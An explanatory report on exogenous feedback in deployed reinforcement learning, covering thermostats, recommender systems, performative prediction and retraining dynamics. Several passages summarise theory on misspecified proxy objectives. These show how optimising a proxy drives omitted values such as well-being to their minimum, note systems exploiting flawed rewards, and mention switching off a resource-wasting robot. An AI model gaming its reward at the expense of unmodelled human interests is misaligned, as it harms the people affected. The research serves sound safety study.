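# Exogenous feedback in deployed reinforcement learning: how optimised systems cause effects outside their reward and planning horizon

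## Reinforcement learning and its three kinds of feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to act by trial and error. Its designers supply a numerical reward instead of specifying the right action for each situation, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers and firms have tried the method on games, robots, traffic, electricity supply and video app feeds. Outside the laboratory, a system's surroundings may change in response to it, including in ways its designers left out of the calculation. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, called this response exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, and linked it to the risks that a system passes on to others.

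### States, actions and rewards

A smart thermostat in a house illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Its observation is the indoor temperature, which it measures about every minute. Its action is to run the furnace or leave it off, and its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The state is everything about the house that affects what the temperature will do next, whether or not a sensor measures it. The reward function assigns a number to each moment. For example, a designer might deduct one point for every degree between the actual temperature and the target, and a little more for fuel.

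A comfortable minute is worth little if it leads to a cold evening, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total over time. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, write that total as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The planning horizon $H$ sets how far ahead consequences count at all. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of each further step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now, and one fifty steps away for about half a per cent. At $\gamma = 0$ only the present step matters.

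Most of the theory also assumes that you can predict the next state as accurately from the current state and action as from the whole past. This is called the Markov assumption, after the mathematician Andrey Markov.

$$\mathbb{P}(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,\dots,s_t,a_0,\dots,a_t)=\mathbb{P}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

A state that contains only air temperature violates this assumption, because a room at 18 degrees will warm up if its radiators are hot but not if they are cold. Designers usually add the last few readings to the state, which works for radiators because their heat affects recent temperatures. It works less well for a tenant's slowly changing habits or an electricity tariff that went up last month.

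The specification is the designer's choice of states, observations, actions, reward and horizon. The application domain is the part of the world where the system runs, including everything the specification leaves out. A policy can be optimal for the specification and still suit the domain badly. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues give the example of Twitter, where a system can maximise the time people spend on the site, but its users presumably want to share and read things that mean something to them.

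In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, a model learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new one. A video app that records how long people watch could use supervised learning to predict watch time, or reinforcement learning to increase it.

### Control, behavioural and exogenous feedback

Control feedback is the loop in which a fixed policy reacts to what it observes. A thermostat turns the furnace on when the temperature falls, the furnace warms the room, and the thermostat turns it off again. Cruise control works this way, and so does a doctor who adjusts a dose by a set schedule. Engineers have long built such loops without machine learning. The result can look intelligent because the actions keep adjusting to the readings, even though the rule never changes.

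In behavioural feedback, data from operation change the policy. A smart thermostat might evaluate how steady it has kept a room's temperature and then change how soon it starts the furnace, or heat more aggressively in winter. The algorithm learns from readings taken in rooms that earlier versions of the policy heated, so each policy affects the data used to update it. It also has to balance exploring (trying an unfamiliar setting to see what happens) against exploiting the settings that have worked so far.

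Exogenous feedback occurs when a deployed policy changes the application domain itself. Finer control over heating, for example, may change what a household considers comfortable, as well as the electrical load of buildings, towns and whole regions. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) adds that warmer rooms make other appliances draw more power, which affects the bill, and that the occupants dress and behave differently. These side effects can then alter the temperature that the thermostat measures, over weeks or seasons instead of minutes. A reward function based on temperature and fuel use does not account for the harm they cause.

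The table follows the scheme in the white paper and the Reward Reports paper, with the thermostat added.

| Kind of feedback | Channel | What it does to the dynamics | Part of the specification | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Between system and environment | Reaction | Actions | Switches the furnace |
| Behavioural | Exploring and exploiting (white paper); policy and reward (Reward Reports) | Evaluation | Rewards | Learns when to switch |
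| Exogenous | Between environment and application domain | Drift | States and observations | Changes what people call comfortable and how they load the grid |

The last row presumably includes states and observations because an outside change can reach the system only through what the system measures, and may not reach it at all. The thermostat is a thought experiment throughout. Measurements of thermostats on real grids belong in the discussion of power systems.

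Whether an effect counts as exogenous depends as much on how the problem is specified as on the world. For example, a viewer may grow bored of seeing the same topic. A policy that observes the viewing history and plans over many videos can predict the boredom and vary its choices, so the effect falls under control feedback. A model that scores each video on its own cannot represent boredom, so engineers who use such models add hand-made rules for novelty and diversity. In the white paper's terms, the boredom is then exogenous, even though nothing about the viewer has changed.

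In principle, then, a designer could bring any outside effect into the specification by widening the observations and lengthening the horizon. In the Reward Reports paper, Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this can succeed in practice and call exogenous feedback "fundamentally unavoidable". That seems right, since no specification can include everything about a city or an electricity market, but it shows only that some effect will always remain outside. We would have to measure how large the remaining effects are, and whether they do any harm, in each domain.

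### Three terms that are easy to confuse with it

Distribution shift is the standard name for a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, whatever the cause. A hard winter shifts a thermostat's readings, and so does a household that has got used to warm rooms, put away its pullovers and started to override the settings. The two shifts may look much alike in the log. Gilbert and colleagues want a concept that names one cause, the interaction between the deployed system and its surroundings.

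The distinction matters for retraining. The cold would have come under any policy, and the thermostat can adapt to it by retraining on winter data. The household's habits are partly a product of the policy, so a retrained thermostat may change them again and have to readapt. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what would have happened under a different policy, and a log from a single policy alone is not enough to determine that.

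An externality is a cost or benefit to someone whose interests are not part of the decision-maker's objective. Suppose that thousands of thermostats learn to preheat at five in the afternoon, and the utility must start an expensive power station to meet the demand. If neighbours without such a thermostat then pay more for electricity, that is an externality, even if it never affects the thermostats' data. It becomes feedback when the higher price leads owners to lower their target temperatures, because this changes the data the system receives. Feedback can also occur without an externality, as when a family starts dressing more lightly indoors, which changes the conditions the thermostat works in but imposes no cost on anyone else.

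The definition of exogenous feedback is less strict than this. It requires only that the domain shift in response to the system, and the Reward Reports paper at one point describes a flow outward, from the environment to "adjacent entities". In the thermostat example, however, the effect does return to the system, and the word "feedback" suggests that it should.

The third confusion is a plain clash of vocabulary. Operations researchers, who study problems such as stock control, work with exogenous Markov decision processes, or Exo-MDPs. There the exogenous part is what the system *cannot* influence. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, split the state into two components, $s = (x, \xi)$. In a warehouse $x$ is the stock on hand and $\xi$ is customer demand. If the manager orders a quantity $a$, the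 next stock level is

$$x_{h+1}=\max\{x_h+a_h-\xi_{h+1},\,0\}$$

while demand follows a random process of its own, independent of both the stock and the orders.

Because demand in this setting does not depend on past orders, one recorded series of demand can be used to evaluate every possible ordering policy, and Liang and colleagues prove that a learner can do well without deliberate exploration. Exogenous feedback in the sense of Gilbert and colleagues is close to the opposite case. If customers learn that a shop is often out of stock and go elsewhere, demand does depend on past orders, and replaying the old series gives the wrong result for a new policy. For the thermostat, the weather is exogenous in the operations researchers' sense, and the family's changed idea of comfort is exogenous in Gilbert and colleagues' sense. The rest of this report uses the word in the latter sense.

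### Which deployed systems count

Few everyday systems run on reinforcement learning from end to end. The 2022 white paper listed some reasons: a video platform chooses among millions of items, human behaviour depends on things an app cannot measure, and a firm can retrain a large model at most daily. Many companies instead used supervised models to predict clicks or watch time, and hand-designed rules to act on the predictions.

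Gilbert and colleagues include such systems anyway. Engineers who watch the metrics, adjust the rules and refit the model are doing by hand what a learning algorithm would do automatically, which the white paper calls "human-driven RL". Repeated retraining, in which a model is refitted to data gathered while its earlier versions were in use, translates fairly directly into the terms above. The state is the population the model faces, the action is the model's parameters, the policy is the rule for updating them, and the reward is accuracy on the population after it has responded. Suppose a celebrity's face in a thumbnail predicts clicks. A recommender favours such thumbnails, makers of poor videos start to use them, and the prediction gets worse. Performative prediction, a field that emerged around 2020, is the mathematical study of this loop.

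Contextual bandits fall in between. These algorithms, common in targeted advertising, choose an action for each situation, learn from the reward, and assume that the choice does not affect which situations come next. They explore, and so have behavioural feedback, but they do not plan. According to the white paper, this means that a bandit cannot plan a long manipulation of its users, but also that every lasting effect it has on them becomes exogenous by default.

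This definition is broad enough to cover nearly any model that someone updates after release, and the Reward Reports paper extends it to chatbots whose parameters stay fixed while their users and the web change. The breadth is reasonable for studying exogenous feedback, because the domain responds to what a system does, whatever its algorithm. But some arguments depend on planning, such as the worry that a system will learn to change its users' tastes because doing so raises its reward. These arguments apply fully only to systems that plan, so it matters how many such systems there are.

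### How much reinforcement learning recommenders use

Accounts conflict on how widely recommender systems use reinforcement learning. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write that reinforcement learning methods "remain largely experimental" and that platforms do not yet deploy them widely. (Dean is also an author of the white paper.) The standard design they describe is predictive. One neural network encodes the user and another encodes the item. The system then retrieves the items whose encodings best match the user's, and further models rank them.

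Papers from the platforms themselves show more activity than this verdict suggests. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a single generative model that replaces the usual chain of retrieval and ranking stages and handles about a quarter of the queries in the company's main app and its Lite version. Time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in the Lite version, but those gains come from the new architecture as a whole, of which reinforcement learning is one component. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 512 candidate videos for each of a randomly chosen 1% of users, and a second model scores each candidate by the user's predicted engagement, which serves as the reward. This preference objective has no term for the user's later visits.

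Reinforcement learning has an even narrower role at Pinterest. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in production on the site's home feed that leaves the existing ranking model unchanged. For each request, the system chooses one of 49 combinations of values for two weights in the formula that combines the model's predictions. Its discount factor is 0 and it models no transitions between states, so it is a contextual bandit. Successful sessions, a core engagement measure at the company, rose by 0.13%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test of a similar idea on Pinterest's advertisements, where it beat manual tuning on click-through rate in an online experiment.

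Two other papers use longer planning horizons. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a policy that maximises value over a whole session with a greedy one that maximises immediate reward. In an online test on 40 million users of a video platform, the session-level policy did better on every measure of feedback. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) has the longest horizon, as it optimises for the lasting value of the relationship between a viewer and a content author. Its system ran on Kwai's live-streaming feed for 20% of users, more than 20 million people, from July to October 2024, and the paper reports 38.64% more revenue. A trial on Kuaishou's short-video feed followed in November and December.

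All of these figures come from companies reporting on their own products, and companies seldom publish failed trials. Even so, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), several of them at Kuaishou, say in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* that applying reinforcement learning directly to generative recommenders often makes training unstable and recommendations worse. They tested their own remedy on public benchmarks, not on live users. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, finds that successes across industries depend heavily on accurate simulators. For recommender systems, however, no one has an accurate simulator of a platform's audience.

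"Largely experimental" therefore seems too strong a description of reinforcement learning as a component, since at least two large platforms use it in production, but about right for recommenders that plan over weeks or months. Most deployed systems optimise one item or one request at a time, so any effect of a recommendation on the user's next visit, or on what creators decide to make, is exogenous to them.

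## How an effect falls outside the optimisation

A short planning horizon is one reason why a system's optimisation can miss its effects, and there are at least four others. They are easier to tell apart if we divide the world into two parts. Let $s_t$ be the state that the designer has modelled, and $z_t$ everything else in the application domain. At each step the action $a_t$ can move both:

$$s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,z_t),\qquad z_{t+1}\sim Q(\cdot\mid z_t,s_t,a_t)$$

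For the thermostat, $s$ might hold the recent temperatures, while $z$ holds the family's habits, the load on the grid and the neighbours' bills. The designer's model usually contains only the first formula, with $z$ fixed or treated as noise. The optimiser then searches for the policy with the highest reward, ignoring the second formula.

In the warehouse problem of Liang and colleagues, by contrast, $z$ is customer demand, which the warehouse's orders cannot change. An effect on the modelled state $s$ can also fall outside the optimisation if it comes too late or is given too little weight.

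### Five ways to drop out

An effect that arrives after the horizon ends has zero weight in the optimisation, however large it is. The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues gives the example of an automated car with a very short horizon, which may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. The brakes wear out sooner and other drivers start to react defensively, but both effects come after the manoeuvre is over. Lambert and colleagues point out that the horizon determines which harms a system passes on, even if its objective (say, the shortest travel time) stays the same.

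Discounting has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off. Suppose that an action earns $g$ once, immediately, and costs $L$ at every step from step $d$ onwards, for ever. The discounted cost is

$$L\sum_{t=d}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}=L\,\frac{\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}$$

and the optimiser chooses the action whenever $g$ is larger than this. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 500$, the factor after $L$ is about 0.66. A gain of 1 therefore justifies a loss of 1 at every step from step 500 on. Without discounting, the loss over the first 10,000 steps adds up to 9,500, and it keeps growing. The optimiser has made no mistake here. The state may include the variable that carries the harm, and the reward may count it in full.

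The required gain depends heavily on $\gamma$. At 0.999, the same action would need a gain of more than about 606. Lambert and colleagues suggest that researchers in the lab may commonly tune the horizon until the system behaves as they want. Anyone who tunes $\gamma$ this way also sets how much every delayed harm counts, perhaps without meaning to. The length of a step matters too. For a thermostat that acts once a minute, 500 steps is a little over eight hours. A change in the family's habits three months from now is about 130,000 steps away, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ its weight is so small that a computer would normally round it to zero.

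Even when the horizon is long and $\gamma$ is close to 1, an effect can fall outside the optimisation if the state omits the variable that carries it. Many reinforcement learning algorithms evaluate an action by its immediate reward plus an estimated value for the next state. If a run of warm evenings changes what the family finds comfortable, the thermostat still records the next state as 21 degrees at seven o'clock, as it would if their habits had not changed. Both cases get the same estimated value, so the estimate does not attribute the change in habits to the actions that caused it. An algorithm that adds up the actual rewards over several months could in principle detect the loss, but it would have to separate that loss from the effects of the weather, the holidays and everything else in those months.

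Designers often have good reasons to leave variables out, such as limited computing power or faster learning. But leaving them out can burden other people. Lambert and colleagues mention a self-driving car whose sensors cover only the road surface, which leaves pedestrians responsible for their own safety.

An effect can also be fully observable and still have no weight in the reward. A thermostat might receive a reading of the grid's load every minute and predict the load perfectly. If its reward counts only temperature and fuel, two actions that differ only in their effect on the grid get the same score. If the action that is worse for the grid keeps the room a hundredth of a degree closer to the target for the same fuel, it always scores higher.

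Finally, a system may treat each user as a separate episode, with its own states, actions and rewards. On a video platform with a million users, for example, showing one user a sensational video might raise her reward by 1 but also encourage creators to make more such videos, which would lower every user's reward by 0.00001. The loss is negligible in her own episode but adds up to 10 across all users. If the system makes the same choice for everyone, each user gains 1 from her own video and loses 10 from the combined effect of all the choices.

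The platform's data include this loss, but it lowers the baseline by the same amount whichever video a user sees, so comparing videos does not reveal it. Experimenters who treat only some users have the same problem, which they call interference. Lambert and colleagues describe a real-world version, in which a news recommender optimised for clicks leads editors to write clickbait headlines. All readers share the stock of articles, and it belongs to no single reader's episode.

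An effect can fall outside the optimisation in several of these ways at once, so fixing one may not be enough. For example, raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 does not make the system account for the neighbours' bills if the reward leaves them out.

### Why optimisation worsens what it ignores

Leaving a quantity out of the objective is harmful mainly when the quantity then gets worse, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect that it will. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes and a human wants more of each, but a resource constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once. The human gives a robot a proxy, an objective that refers to only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

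Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The human's utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is difficult to measure and well-being extremely difficult.

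The table shows this example from a starting point chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The lowest possible value of each attribute is zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation helps, because the platform has little revenue and more than enough diversity and well-being. Utility peaks when all four attributes are equal. The robot continues past that point because the proxy can still rise, and the human ends up worse off than at the start.

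The omitted attributes end at zero because, if one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy further by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any proxy that increases with each attribute it includes, every omitted attribute settles at its minimum if the process settles.

That may be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. Write $U(s)$ for the human's utility and $C(s)\le 0$ for the resource constraint. The first condition is that the set

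$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact for every utility level $u$. Loosely, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility you name, however low, there is a minimum for that attribute low enough that full optimisation of the proxy brings utility down to your level or below it.

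The proof extends the earlier argument. It starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all feasible states with utility of at least $u$. The robot can raise the score further by lowering the omitted attribute, so the best state for the proxy must have utility below $u$. This holds for any optimisation method.

The compactness condition is weaker than it looks, because diminishing returns are roughly enough to satisfy it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The condition holds if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, if each additional unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resource, and if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows.

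The conclusion fails in several cases. If the robot can always trade one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue, and the human values both equally, it can keep trading indefinitely without making the human worse off. If the omitted attributes cannot fall far, the damage is limited, as in the table. The model also assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, which is not always true. For example, a thermostat that stops overheating a house may please the family and also reduce demand on the grid.

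Two further exceptions depend on how people use the robot. If it can hold every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. The human can also replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with the human's reactions and never sacrifices an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees. If the robot can waste those resources, it might destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny rise in revenue, and the human's only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

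Companies revise their objectives, so optimising a single proxy for ever is an extreme case. We cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular platform is still approaching the peak in the table or has already passed it.

Neth objected in 2026 that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model considers only proxies that omit attributes, when a proxy might mention all of them in simplified form, according to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026). Cross and colleagues find a condition under which ruinous proxies of this kind also exist. Their example of a railway junction with two switches, and so four settings, shows how small an error can be enough. The proxy assigns three settings the same values that people do, but it assigns the highest value to the setting in which two trains crash. These proofs show that a bad proxy can pass a test of accuracy.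 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is stronger in one respect, because under its conditions every proxy that omits an attribute turns out badly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any fixed objective defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability to the right level produces valuable results. They also note that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed reward have been harmless and that designers could typically fix them. They add that it is unclear whether scenarios such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid.

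Some errors in a reward can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, which adjust a system so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Such a system can get stuck on mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time, and a proxy reward that wrongly scores a mediocre output as bad can help the system move past them sooner. But this result concerns the speed of learning, and the error is a wrong score for one output, not the omission of something people care about.

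The mechanism is the main part that carries over to exogenous feedback. Stronger optimisation tends to reduce anything outside the reward that competes with the reward for a limited resource, such as users' attention or grid capacity. Where they don't compete for a limited resource, stronger optimisation could increase or reduce it.

### Effects that return and effects that do not

An effect returns to the system only if the change in $z$ alters the states or rewards that the system later records. The deployer then sees the effect as drift, such as a fall in watch time or forecasts becoming less accurate.

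If an effect does not feed back to the system, the harm cannot show up in the system's own performance figures. If a self-driving car leaves pedestrians to look out for themselves and they learn to wait at the kerb, its journey times may look excellent. To detect the harm, someone has to ask the pedestrians or measure how long they wait. The deployer has no commercial reason to do this unless customers, courts or regulators give it one.

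A returning effect that lowers the reward gives the deployer a reason to look for the cause, but the reason may be weak. The loss may appear years later, after the team responsible has moved on. It may also fall mostly on others. If ten platforms of equal size draw on the same creators, a platform that degrades their work bears about a tenth of the damage. Frequent retraining can also hide the loss, because each new model adapts to the changed conditions and restores some of the accuracy.

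An effect can also return and *raise* the reward. A viewer who develops a compulsive habit watches more, so a platform that measures success by watch time will see an improvement and have a reason to continue.

We can therefore infer little about how much harm an effect does from whether it returns. Company data are far more likely to reveal effects that return than effects that do not, so the evidence may underrepresent the more harmful effects.

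### Whether a better specification could remove it

A designer could in principle close any of the five gaps by lengthening the horizon, raising the discount factor, adding a variable to the state, adding a term to the reward, or making the episode cover the whole population. But Gilbert and colleagues doubt that observations can be rich enough and horizons long enough to capture every effect, so they call exogenous feedback unavoidable.

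Learning theory gives some idea of the cost. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers systems with hidden outside variables and measures regret, the reward that a learner loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. Suppose that it learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and that the outside variables have an effective dimension of $r$ (roughly, the number of independent ways in which they vary). Then no algorithm can guarantee a total regret below the order of

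$$H\,r\,\sqrt{K}$$

The average loss per episode is this figure divided by $K$, or $Hr/\sqrt{K}$. If $r$ doubles, the learner needs four times as many episodes to keep the average loss constant, and if $H$ doubles as well, it needs sixteen times as many. Part of the increase with $H$ arises because a longer episode has more reward to lose. However, the basic model assumes that actions cannot influence the outside variables, and a learner that has to allow for such influence faces a problem at least as hard.

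The wider an effect is, the fewer episodes there are to learn about it from. A company that observes 10,000 households through a winter has 10,000 episodes from which to learn how heating changes a family's habits, but only one from which to learn how the households' thermostats together affect the regional grid.

Bringing the whole population into one episode forces the designer to simplify again, because thirty thermostats that can each be on or off have more than a billion joint settings, and the simplification leaves something out. A longer horizon may also give a system more ways to act on its surroundings and so create new outside effects, which is one reason designers disagree about lengthening it.

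Contracts cannot cover every eventuality, and reward functions have a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, argues that a perfect reward specification is "routinely not possible" for comparable reasons, including engineering limits on the rewards that designers can deploy. People who draft contracts sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect a court with better information to fill them later, but no comparable institution fills the gaps in a reward function unless someone sets one up.

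A sceptic could accept all this and still ask why exogenous feedback needs its own name. If every gap corresponds to a flaw in the horizon, discount factor, state, reward or episodes, then it is simply misspecification. If the environment changes over time, reinforcement learning already calls this non-stationarity and has methods to deal with it, such as giving more weight to recent data.

The usual methods for handling non-stationarity, like those for distribution shift, ignore what caused the change. Suppose a family's preferred temperature rises by 0.1 degrees a month. If it rises because the occupants are getting older, the thermostat should follow. But it may rise because they get used to last month's temperature and the thermostat always heats the house 0.1 degrees above that. Then each adjustment causes the next, and after three years the house is 3.6 degrees warmer.

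Exogenous feedback is a kind of misspecification, but that word suggests that a correct specification was available at the start, and the example in the table shows how this can be false. Revenue and engagement quality have the highest sensitivities at the starting point, so they are the right attributes for the proxy at that point and the ones Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell would have the human choose. Optimising the proxy then makes it wrong, because diversity and well-being become more sensitive only after the robot has depleted them.

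There may also be no agreed answer for the designer to find. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a system has yet to learn something about what people want, from normative indeterminacy, where no standard or consensus exists yet. How much weight a thermostat should give to the neighbours' bills seems to be a case of indeterminacy. The people affected would have to settle it among themselves, because more temperature data will not answer it.

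These replies justify a separate concept, but "unavoidable" is still too strong a word for each individual effect. Lambert and colleagues say exogenous feedback is "by definition" difficult for a designer to predict. That is a poor definition, because designers can leave out effects they know about. A better test is whether the specification omits the effect. A company that knows its thermostats all start heating at five o'clock can spread out their starting times. If it doesn't, the extra load on the grid is still exogenous to the optimisation, but the company could have avoided it.

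## Retraining in a world that responds

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce what they call performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they are about. The usual response to the resulting drift in the data is to retrain the model. The paper examines whether repeated retraining eventually settles on a stable model, and whether that model is a good one.

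Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that the world produces while that model is in use. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a data point $z$. Each round of retraining picks the model that would have done best on the data its predecessor produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its deployment produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it minimises $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$, where the data distribution $D(\theta)$ changes with each candidate model $\theta$. Retraining holds the data fixed while it searches, so it doesn't account for how the data would change under each candidate. A stable model therefore has the lowest loss on the data it produces, but another model can still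 achieve a lower loss once the world has responded to it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a food-delivery app decides how heavily to promote late-night orders. Let $\theta$ be the amount of promotion and $z$ the revenue that each unit brings in. Promotion costs $\theta^2/2$, so the app wants to maximise

$$\theta z-\frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

If the app takes $z$ as given, its best choice is $\theta=z$. But customers tire of promotion, so $z$ becomes $1-e\theta$, where $e$ measures how strongly they respond. Each retraining therefore sets $\theta_{t+1}=1-e\theta_t$.

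With $e=0.5$ and no promotion at the start, the app sets promotion to 1, then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625. Each round halves the distance to the stable point at $1/(1+e)$, or 0.67. If the app accounted for customers' responses by putting $1-e\theta$ into its objective before maximising, it would choose $1/(1+2e)$, or 0.50, and earn more with less promotion.

Suppose the delivery scooters also keep the neighbours awake, which costs them $0.3\theta$. With this cost included, the best amount of promotion is 0.35. Neither of the app's own solutions changes, because its revenue and costs don't include the neighbours' lost sleep.

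In this example the neighbours gain when the app learns to anticipate its customers' response, because promotion causes fatigue. If promotion instead created a habit, so that $z=1+0.25\theta$, anticipating the response would lead the app to promote more.

| Response of customers | Solution | Promotion | App's profit | Neighbours' cost | Profit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, $z=1-0.5\theta$ | Stable | 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
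| | Optimal for the app | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| | Best with neighbours counted | 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.105 | 0.123 |
| Habit, $z=1+0.25\theta$ | Stable | 1.33 | 0.889 | 0.400 | 0.489 |
| | Optimal for the app | 2.00 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| | Best with neighbours counted | 1.40 | 0.910 | 0.420 | 0.490 |

With habit-forming promotion, the naive app happens to come close to the best overall outcome. The app that understands its customers earns 0.111 more than the naive app and leaves the neighbours 0.200 worse off. Much of the research below is about moving from stable solutions to optimal ones, and these numbers are a reason not to assume that doing so benefits outsiders.

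### When retraining does not settle

If customers respond more strongly, retraining overshoots. At $e=1.5$ the stable point is 0.4, but an app that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.25, then 0.63, 0.06 and 0.91, with each swing 1.5 times as large as the last. Promotion cannot fall below zero, so the app ends up alternating between 0 and 1 forever. At $e=1$ the swings stay the same size.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this threshold, which rests on three conditions. The world must have limited sensitivity, meaning that a change of one unit in $\theta$ shifts the data by at most $e$. (They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, roughly the amount of probability one has to move times how far one has to move it.) The loss must be smooth, so that its gradient changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters or the data. It must also be strongly convex, which means that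 it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\alpha$ everywhere. Retraining then converges to a unique stable point whenever

$$e<\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $e\beta/\alpha$. In the delivery example $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, which gives the threshold of 1.

If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. One of the paper's examples could describe a traffic forecast. A model predicts the probability that a road will jam. If the prediction is at least a half, every driver avoids the road and it stays clear. If the prediction is lower, they all take it and it jams. With retraining, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 and is wrong every time. No forecast is stable, and the optimal one is a half.

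The need for strong convexity is less obvious, because in ordinary supervised learning a lack of curvature mostly slows optimisation down. But suppose the loss is linear in $\theta$, and $\theta$ must lie between −1 and 1. The best choice is then always one of the two ends, and a tiny change in the data can flip it to the other. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can then jump back and forth forever, no matter how weakly the world responds.

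If the delivery app moves only halfway to its new best choice each time, it converges even at $e=1.5$, because each swing is a quarter the size of the one before. Smaller steps help here because fatigue counteracts the app's changes. If promotion instead creates a strong enough habit, smaller steps only slow the divergence. The paper's guarantee for gradient steps has to cover both cases, so it is stricter than the one for full retraining. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, it requires a sensitivity below one half.

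When retraining converges, the distance between the stable model and an optimal one is at most $2Le/\alpha$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the delivery app at $e=0.5$, the true distance is 0.17, but the bound is 1, which excludes nothing because promotion lies between 0 and 1. The bound is more informative when the response is weak.

Perdomo and colleagues ran their simulation on a public credit-scoring dataset. They used a formula for how applicants change features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. These changes never affect whether an applicant defaults, so the simulation models people gaming a score rather than the self-fulfilling interest rate described at the start of the paper.

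### From predictions to policies

In reinforcement learning a deployed policy can change two things, the rewards and the way one state leads to another. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the framework to cover both. Write $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ for the total discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in the environment that policy $\pi'$ brings about. A policy $\pi_S$ is performatively stable, and a policy $\pi_P$ performatively optimal, if

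$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\pi_S},\qquad \pi_P\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\pi}$$

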